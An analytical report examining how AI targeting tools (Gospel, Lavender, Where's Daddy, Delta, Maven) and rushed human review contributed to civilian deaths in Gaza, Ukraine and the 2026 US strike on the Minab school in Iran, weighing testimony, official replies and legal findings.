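| Nominations a day | Time to check each | Wrong strikes |
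|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours 17 minutes | almost none |
| 240 | 39 minutes | 2 |
| 500 | 17 minutes | 11.5 |
| 2,000 | 2 minutes | 91 |

In this example, the software can free time. The staff could handle almost five times as many nominations as before without more wrong strikes, or handle the old number and eliminate nearly all wrong strikes. The outcome depends on how many nominations the commander asks for. The recent record suggests that armed forces use much of the gain to strike more targets, as US forces did when they hit over 1,000 on the first day of the Iran war. Nadibaidze and colleagues list speed and scale as both a possible advantage of decision support and a source of risk.

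The table also leaves out two problems that Stewart and Hinds raise. People understand a situation partly by working through it themselves. An officer who receives a finished plan may know less about the town, its roads and its aid agencies than one who spent three hours finding the target, and may need longer to notice that something is wrong. Acting at once also removes options that a delay would create, such as warning the residents or calling off the strike.

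Better software cannot shorten the time it takes to collect some information. To protect civilians, armed forces often study the "pattern of life" at a site, which is who comes and goes and when. If families collect flour from a warehouse every Friday, drone footage from Monday to Thursday will not show them. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the US commander for the region said his forces had not had time to study the pattern of life. Old footage would have been a poor substitute because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

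## Target recommendations in Gaza and Ukraine

The most detailed public account of people approving AI recommendations under time pressure comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Most of it comes from two investigations that the news site +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The sources spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what they said.

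### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It combines data from sources that, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank, include drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains how such a system could recommend a family home. If satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link a suspect to the same address, the software suggests that address, which in Gaza would probably be his family's home.

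The software greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said the military had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, or about 430 a day. It had struck at most 6,231 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. These totals do not show how many targets came from Gospel. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source, who worked in the unit that produces targets, said staff followed a checklist and felt judged by how many targets they generated.

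Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Abraham's sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) traced its probable method to a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning, which here means scoring people by their likeness to suspected members of an armed group. Developers label only those suspects, so the model has no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from.

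A 2021 book by the unit's commander gives examples of traits that could raise a score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. It is not known whether Lavender uses them. If it does, the war would have made them less informative. By late November 2023 the UN counted 1.7 million people displaced within Gaza, so a new address was normal for most of the population.

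Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The organization also warned that a phone's location is a poor guide to where a particular person is, because people in a war zone change numbers and devices, and the usual tracking methods are not precise enough for an air strike.

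### From a score to an approved strike

Before this war, an officer who wanted to have a militant killed at home had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish when he was there. That was feasible for a list of a few dozen men. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the military decided to treat every member of the wing as a target, although it had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

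Four of the sources said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people. B., a senior officer, called this the peak, because the number depended on the score at which a man counted as a Hamas operative. On days with too few targets, staff attacked people with lower scores. At times the military defined an operative more broadly, and the system then proposed police officers and civil defence workers as targets. The peak is about 7,000 higher than Israel's estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members. Some of the difference may be members of Islamic Jihad, another armed group whose members Lavender was also used to find.

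Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The widely quoted error rate of 10 percent comes from this check. The military then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence.

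Because staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, the 10 percent is the share of flags that were wrong. On a list of 37,000, that is about 3,700 people. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The staff's definition of a correct result matters more. Abraham reports that they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, but B. described the 10 percent who were wrongly marked as people outside its military wing. If the checkers counted police officers as correct results, more than one in ten people on the list were not fighters. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers, so the same loose definition may have affected both the training and the test. The error rate would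 also have risen whenever staff lowered the threshold score. It is unclear whether the checkers had independent evidence or looked only at the surveillance data that Lavender had used.

The sources said that for junior targets, reviewers checked only whether the person was male, since the military wings have no women in their ranks. A reviewer could tell the sex from a voice. B., who described himself as having "zero added value as a human", said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day.

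This check could catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a phone had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man. If the sources are right, the check caught none of the civilian men wrongly marked as targets. Listening for a male voice for an hour instead of 20 seconds would have produced the same result.

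Officers put marked names into tracking programs such as Where's Daddy, which alerted them when a man was at home. One source said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case, a man was at home at 8 pm and the air force bombed the building at 3 am. Staff later learned he had moved his family to another house in the meantime. Two other families with children were in the building.

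Two sources said the Israeli military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks of the war. B. recalled that the military barely considered civilian deaths in the first week, then cut the limit from 15 to five, and later raised it again. The limit was far higher for senior commanders. One source said the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths in the strike on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. By comparison, a US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

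Software estimated how many civilians a strike on a house would kill by taking the number of people who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If ten people had lived in a house and half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, the software counted five. The sources said that staff had watched houses to check the number in earlier wars but no longer did, and that in one case they bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

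Human Rights Watch found some support for this account in a file that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. The file divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a census from about ten years earlier. Human Rights Watch could not be certain how the military used the file. But an average for a block cannot show which houses are empty and which have taken in neighbours. The estimated deaths from a strike could therefore have been within the limit while the actual deaths were several times higher.

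The military reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. The sources often did not know how many civilians a strike had killed, or even whether it had killed the man they were after. Without such checks, nobody could find out whether the 10 percent error rate still held. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it.

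Some of the officers defended the procedure. One argued that in a war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the military has to accept some errors. B. said that everyone in the target room, including himself, had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort a person's judgement, and software could make the choice of names more consistent, but the same officers described the mood around them as vengeful, and people in that mood set the score and the number of permitted deaths.

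The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said that the military authorised the general use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks and tracked everyone on them only some weeks later. Another remembered the high limits on civilian casualties lasting for most of his service. The officers may have worked in different units or misremembered dates, but the inconsistencies make it hard to say how many strikes followed the procedure they described.

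### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) has published a detailed reply, last updated in October 2026. The IDF rejects as completely false the claims that its systems select targets autonomously and that it uses them in ways that break international law.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Scores almost everyone in Gaza and marked up to 37,000 people | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
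| Human check on a junior target | About 20 seconds to confirm that the person is male | An analyst's own assessment, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each rank | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Number of people in a house | A statistical estimate that nobody checked | An estimate from all reasonably available information |

The reply also says that an operational commander, not the people who identify targets, decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice as well as intelligence. On this account, Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look, and the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion.

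Most of the reply describes what the regulations require, while Abraham's sources describe what staff did. Both could be accurate if staff ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them in the first weeks. The denial of autonomous selection also doesn't answer the main criticism. The sources said that a person approved each name without checking whether the man was a fighter, not that Lavender launched strikes by itself.

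The military's description of Lavender as a database is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the 2023 presentation, the Unit 8200 officer said that his team ranked people by the system's results and set the threshold. He also said that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the system was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. If it was another system, the description of Lavender could be correct, but that other system was still scoring people.

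Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an earlier military statement about Gospel that set the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match is reassuring if the analyst identifies the target before seeing the recommendation, but if the analyst sees the recommendation first, frequent agreement could equally reflect automation bias.

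Soon after Abraham's report appeared, Opinio Juris tried to reconcile the two accounts by arguing that the tools could be a useful starting point if the military employed enough analysts to investigate every location that Gospel suggested and all 37,000 people whom Lavender marked. Investigating the people alone would take 37,000 hours at an hour each, or about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. The military has not published how many analysts it assigned to this work or how often they rejected a suggestion.

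### What later reporting confirmed and disputed

No independent investigator has been able to test the systems. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, noted that their capabilities could not be determined precisely because the Israeli military had not allowed access to them. It concluded from the available information that the military was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

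The pace of the attacks is better established. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The Israeli military acknowledged that AI helped select many of them and said Gospel reduced civilian casualties.

The military gave a similar answer to a later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. An expert quoted in the investigation said that Israel appeared to have become willing to accept more civilian casualties, and that this, combined with the software's speed and doubtful accuracy, had raised the death toll. The military replied that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. The Jerusalem Post also reported this reply, along with an Israeli intelligence official's assurance that the tools do not make decisions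 autonomously. The expert and the military could both be right, since the military struck so many more targets than before.

In a September 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the researcher Rainer Rehak discussed a legal analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. As long as the military gives no access to the system, any such finding has to rely on officers' testimony and published documents. If Abraham's sources are right about the male-voice check, it is hard to see how the military did everything feasible to verify its junior targets.

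Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a Turkish summary of this investigation, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours after the bombing began, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the military had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the military had not hit 5,000, and when Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. If this is accurate, political leaders were already demanding more strikes nearly two weeks before the military authorised the general use of Lavender's lists.

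### Which deaths a reviewer could have prevented

Civilians in these accounts died for three reasons. In some cases Lavender misidentified a person. In others it identified the man correctly, but the military bombed him at home with his family. The military had also decided in advance to accept many civilian deaths for each target, which made such strikes permissible. One source, A., described a typical calculation as one Hamas operative plus ten civilians in the house. The example below applies this to 100 hypothetical strikes and assumes that everyone in the house dies and that ten of the 100 marked men are civilians.

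| Procedure | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| Strikes on homes, reviewers catch no wrong names | 1,010 |
| Strikes on homes, reviewers catch every wrong name | 900 |
| Strikes on men who are alone, reviewers catch no wrong names | 10 |

Perfect review of the names would have prevented 110 deaths, about 11 percent of the total. The other 900 people died beside a man whom Lavender had correctly identified, so the decision to strike at home accounted for far more deaths than the errors on the list.

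A reviewer is supposed to catch misidentification. A second source on who now held the phone could have exposed many of the errors B. described. Comparing dates of birth could have distinguished some people from militants with the same name and nickname. A last check on the house could have shown that the target had left. The military had reportedly decided that junior targets were not worth the time these checks take.

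The military deliberately struck correctly identified militants at home. The sources said militants were easier to find there than elsewhere, and that in most cases no military activity took place in these houses. The military replied that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses the civilians as human shields. The sources partly agreed, describing tunnels under hospitals and schools, but said this was different from bombing a man who had gone home to sleep. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the more expensive precise ones, and so destroyed whole houses.

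This kind of harm also predates the software. +972 Magazine cites an Associated Press investigation that found that about 89 percent of the people killed in air strikes on family homes in the 2014 war were unarmed residents. The military first used Gospel in an operation in 2021.

Accepting many civilian deaths was a policy, and a reviewer who followed the rules had no reason to object. When the limit on these deaths fell to five, B. said, attacking became very difficult, because the military could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Lowering the limit thus stopped strikes that the check on names would have let through. This could work only where the estimate of how many people were inside was roughly right, which is another reason to check the house.

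The attacks on what the military called "power targets" followed a similar logic. These high-rises and public buildings made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days. Sources told +972 Magazine that staff looked for a floor or half a floor that they could link to Hamas, but that the main aim was to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The military maintained that the buildings contained Hamas headquarters and other assets. A reviewer who confirmed that Hamas had an office on the tenth floor would still need to decide whether the office justified bringing down the whole tower.

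David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions without independent access to the systems. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He is right about responsibility, but he understates what the software contributed. A decision to kill every junior member of Hamas at home would have achieved little while staff had to investigate each man at length. Lavender supplied the names, Where's Daddy signalled when the men were home, and a third program estimated civilian deaths. Together they made the policy workable within weeks.

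### Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known system, Delta, mainly helps soldiers see where the enemy is. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026) describes it as a cloud-based platform that merges live data from satellites, radar, drones and other sources. A Ukrainian military organisation developed it before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. Baryshnikov's *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* explains that soldiers can follow the battlefield on their phones. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes both Delta and Ukraine's partnership with Palantir.

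Most of the objects these tools look for are military. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that AI can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. A tank or rocket launcher near the front is a much safer basis for a recommendation than a man's phone contacts. Context still matters because both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles, so the label "tank" may not show whose it is. Vans and houses near the front pose the same problem as in Gaza.

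The main technical problem in Ukraine is camouflage, which makes automatic targeting miss many targets. This gives developers a practical reason, apart from any ethical one, to keep people involved. A pilot who knows the area may recognise fresh tracks leading to a hedge, or notice that a supposed gun is a decoy. On planning, Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder (2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*) that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" will gain the advantage.

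Martyshchenko reports in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator any more") that some drones now complete a strike without an operator. A soldier quoted there praises software that can spot a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square even when the operator cannot see it. If the operator approves the strike at that distance, nobody has checked what the software marked.

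## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had had about ten years to find public evidence that could have exposed the error. Reviewers in Gaza, by contrast, reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name and had no evidence that could expose most of the errors.

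*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November. Accounts of what happened inside the US military therefore rest mostly on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) and other news organisations. Satellite images provide firmer evidence about the building.

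### A school beside a naval base

The school building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence between the building and the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls were now blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

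*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a September investigation by Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and a Google Maps entry.

The base next to the school was still in use. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places both within the same walled compound. A reviewer who asked only whether the compound was military would have correctly concluded that it was, but would have missed the school inside it.

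The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. The legal blog Lawfire's introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. Placing the school there endangered the children, but it did not make the school a lawful target or relieve the attacker of the duty to verify what the building was.

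### A note that never reached the target database

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry, according to The Decoder. A US official went further, telling AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that too few people in other staffs and agencies learned of it.

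A link between the two systems might have been enough to stop the strike if the analyst's note identified a school. If the note recorded only new walls and entrances, a later reader would still have had to work out what they meant.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the target database, which had known weaknesses. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

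An agency is responsible for keeping each entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war, was probably responsible for the Minab entry. Officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery. But The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

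Sources disagree about what the entry called the building. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described it as an IRGC facility. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, while another knew only that an arms depot in the area was a target. Orenstein (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for the website Just Security, that a lawyer who relied on the old classification would not have discovered the mistake. The same is true of the lawyers in the warehouse example.

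### From an old entry to a first-day target

Over decades, the United States had prepared target lists for a possible war with Iran, and Albergotti's sources thought the Minab compound was probably on one. Staff also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. Many of the sites on the combined lists came from Israeli intelligence, although Israel denies any role in this strike. It is unclear whether the school was an old entry on the strike list or a late addition.

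Staff then entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it for the first day, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. On this account, Maven ranked a building that the database already listed as military; it did not find the site in an image and misidentify it. The error therefore came from an outdated record, although Maven's ranking could make the site look more thoroughly examined than it was.

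Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, and repeatedly prompted them to re-verify old intelligence.

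This kind of alert means that an entry is old, but the entry may still be correct. The number of Iranian targets with such an alert is not public. If most had one, commanders would have needed a much shorter strike list or many more analysts to heed the alerts. That would explain why they bypassed the warnings, but it would also mean they knew the problem was widespread.

Legal advisers normally review a target nomination before it goes to a commander, usually a three-star officer, for approval. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether it requested the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older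 targets may not have received updated vetting because of the speed and scale of the operation.

Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally carry out one more check 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, or who finally approved the target.

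### The morning of 28 February

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 am, and after the news reached the school, staff called parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

The provincial governor said the strike hit the school at about 10:45. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons, aged seven and eight, died, told the Washington Post he remembered arriving at about 11:20 and waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later. His account would put the strike at least 35 minutes after the time the governor gave.

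Torpey writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press (AP) could not verify the number. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reports Amnesty International's finding that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. If the mission is right, the weapon worked as intended and the mistake was in choosing the target.

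### How many people died

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and most foreign reporters could not enter the country. Early figures came from Iranian state media and officials, including Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, cited in the Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a count by Minab's prosecutor. UN special rapporteurs used another figure in a July letter to the US government, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

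| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Names verified by Airwars, a conflict research group | Associated Press | 157, including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor | Shalev | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva | Ali and Stewart | 150 students |
| UN special rapporteurs | OHCHR | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168, most of them children |
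| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |

Some reports give 168 as the total number of deaths and others as the number of children killed, so someone probably misreported it. Airwars has the strongest evidence because it identified the dead by name, and it puts the total between 157 and 168. It also found 34 adults among the dead, including 26 school staff, which does not fit the figure of 14 adults. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

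### More targets and fewer people to check them

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command reported 5,500 by 11 March. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools could turn processes that once took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, but that the pace left less time for additional confirmation.

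The Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm. According to Torpey, these teams had shrunk by about 90 percent across the department, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours. Ten people could do it in just over four working days, but one person would need more than eight weeks. A specialist team would normally check only the more doubtful targets, but someone would first have to identify those.

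Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office also stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. He said people at the Pentagon had known the no-strike list was out of date. It is not public whether the school was on the list. If the school was missing, neither Maven's map nor a check of the list would have revealed a conflict.

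One former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The label was out of date years before the cuts, so they cannot explain the error. But they removed people who might have questioned the label as the number of targets rose sharply.

### What users thought Maven would flag

Some users at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence. The officials Bloomberg cited did not know why. One possible reason is that Maven combines data from many sources on one screen, so a user might assume that it also checks whether the sources agree.

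This belief could lead users to treat a missing warning as evidence that a target was valid. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of the entries on a list are wrong. If the software flagged four out of five wrong entries and no correct ones, only about 1 percent of the unflagged entries would be wrong. If the software could not flag wrong entries, 5 percent would still be wrong. Users who mistakenly believed it could flag them would think the error rate was about a fifth of what it was.

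This would be an error of omission, like those students made in Skitka's flight simulator. The students knew that their aid could fail, whereas Central Command's users reportedly relied on Maven for a check it was not performing.

The belief is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that other systems did warn about old data. The people who saw those warnings may not have been the ones working with Maven's recommendations, or the warnings may not have carried over into Maven. In either case, one group could have bypassed a warning while another was reassured by not seeing one. No public account establishes whether either happened.

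A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. The company's denial is compatible with the officials' account, because software can work as designed while its users trust it to do something else. Palantir added checks for inconsistent intelligence after the strike, which suggests that such checks were technically possible, but not that its contract had required them.

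### Humans, AI or both

By 11 March a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces hit the school by mistake. Officials told The New York Times that they considered it a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. In September officials described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on Maven.

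The September account deserves more weight than Albergotti's on Maven's role because it came after months of investigation, from officials who had taken part in it. Albergotti relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him was about how the military normally chooses targets. But all of these sources are anonymous, and only the Pentagon's report could show how much importance its investigators gave each failure.

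The accounts conflict less than they seem to in the debate over whether humans or AI were to blame. People failed to update the label, overlooked the note and bypassed the warnings. Overreliance on Maven is also a human error, but it could happen only because the system was in use.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, is also uncertain. According to the Washington Post, it was part of the US version of Maven, which suggested and ranked targets and gave their coordinates in the Iran campaign. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers find points of interest. Albergotti described it as a tool for scanning and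 summarising documents.

None of these reports establishes what Claude did with the Minab entry. It could have summarised the record, helped rank it or played no part. A summary that repeated the military label would have looked like further confirmation but added no new evidence. A search of public websites could have found the school.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The formal investigation began in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. The Pentagon said it had given the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then kept it under review.

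Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a public demand for the findings on 13 July. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. By early July, Central Command had not ordered the third stage of the usual battle damage assessment. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month.

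President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and later doubted that anyone could ever say what happened. Cooper acknowledged on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. That acknowledgement does not explain how the school became a target.

### Mistake, breach of law or war crime

In conclusions published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, US forces failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian object, and acted recklessly. The finding is not legally binding, though courts could eventually use it.

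Orenstein had reached a more cautious conclusion in March. He considered the strike a breach of the principle of distinction on its face, because the building was civilian. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, so in its view whether the strike was a breach depends on whether the belief was reasonable. Failing to take reasonable steps to verify the building would be a separate breach, whatever the attackers believed.

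But Orenstein thought it unlikely that the strike was a war crime under the Rome Statute, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. He saw dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge. The accused must have had a duty that they knew or should have known about, and must have culpably failed to perform it, but they need not have intended to hit civilians. The charge applies only to members of the armed forces.

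Orenstein and the mission disagree partly because they applied different legal standards. Orenstein asked whether anyone had intended to attack a civilian object, while the mission relied on recklessness. Timing also played a part, because Orenstein wrote before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. He had said that specific warnings about the misclassification could change commanders' legal position, but the reported warnings were about old data in general.

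Whether a general warning is enough for recklessness may depend on whether one looks at a single target or the whole list. Suppose each of 1,000 old entries independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A commander could argue in good faith that the risk at Minab was small. But the chance that all 1,000 are right is less than one in 20,000, so a commander who approves the list without further checks can be almost certain that at least one strike will hit the wrong thing, without knowing which.

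The US government rejected the findings. The White House said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department dismissed the report as not credible because it came from the Human Rights Council. Neither objection addresses how US staff verified the target. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) makes a more useful criticism, that the mission could have said more to support its conclusion. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to judge what commanders knew without their account.

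It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles. Orenstein writes that after the first strike, parents learned by telephone that children had survived and were sheltering inside, and that two more strikes followed. If that is right, someone may have had time to reassess the target and stop the attack. Karyanipak, however, remembered the missiles arriving within seconds of each other. If so, only the decision made before launch mattered, because there was no time to reassess the target after the first hit.

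### Minab and the four conditions for review

A useful reviewer needs independent evidence, time, skill, and the authority and willingness to refuse. *Independent evidence* was plentiful. The Minab school had a website, a map entry and painted walls, whereas only a lease, which no camera can see, shows what the invented warehouse really is. The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old, but commercial images from 2018 showed the playground. Newer images would have helped, but reviewers may also have missed what the old ones showed. A soccer pitch alone would not have been conclusive, since military bases have them too.

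The time for each target was short, largely because commanders wanted a very large opening attack. There is a military case for hitting a naval base early, before people and equipment disperse. That case is much weaker for a single building whose function nobody had recently confirmed, and the military could have checked the building's function at any point in the preceding years. Even during the final preparations, a one-minute web search for each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 17 hours, or roughly one working day for two people. Searching by coordinates or place name could have found this error, though it would not expose every error.

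Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, the military gained less from the pace than commanders expected when they accepted the risk.

The evidence for a lack of *skill* is less direct. Jack Shanahan, who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. The reported misunderstanding of Maven also suggests poor training. But reading a map labeled "school" does not require much expertise, and at least one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019.

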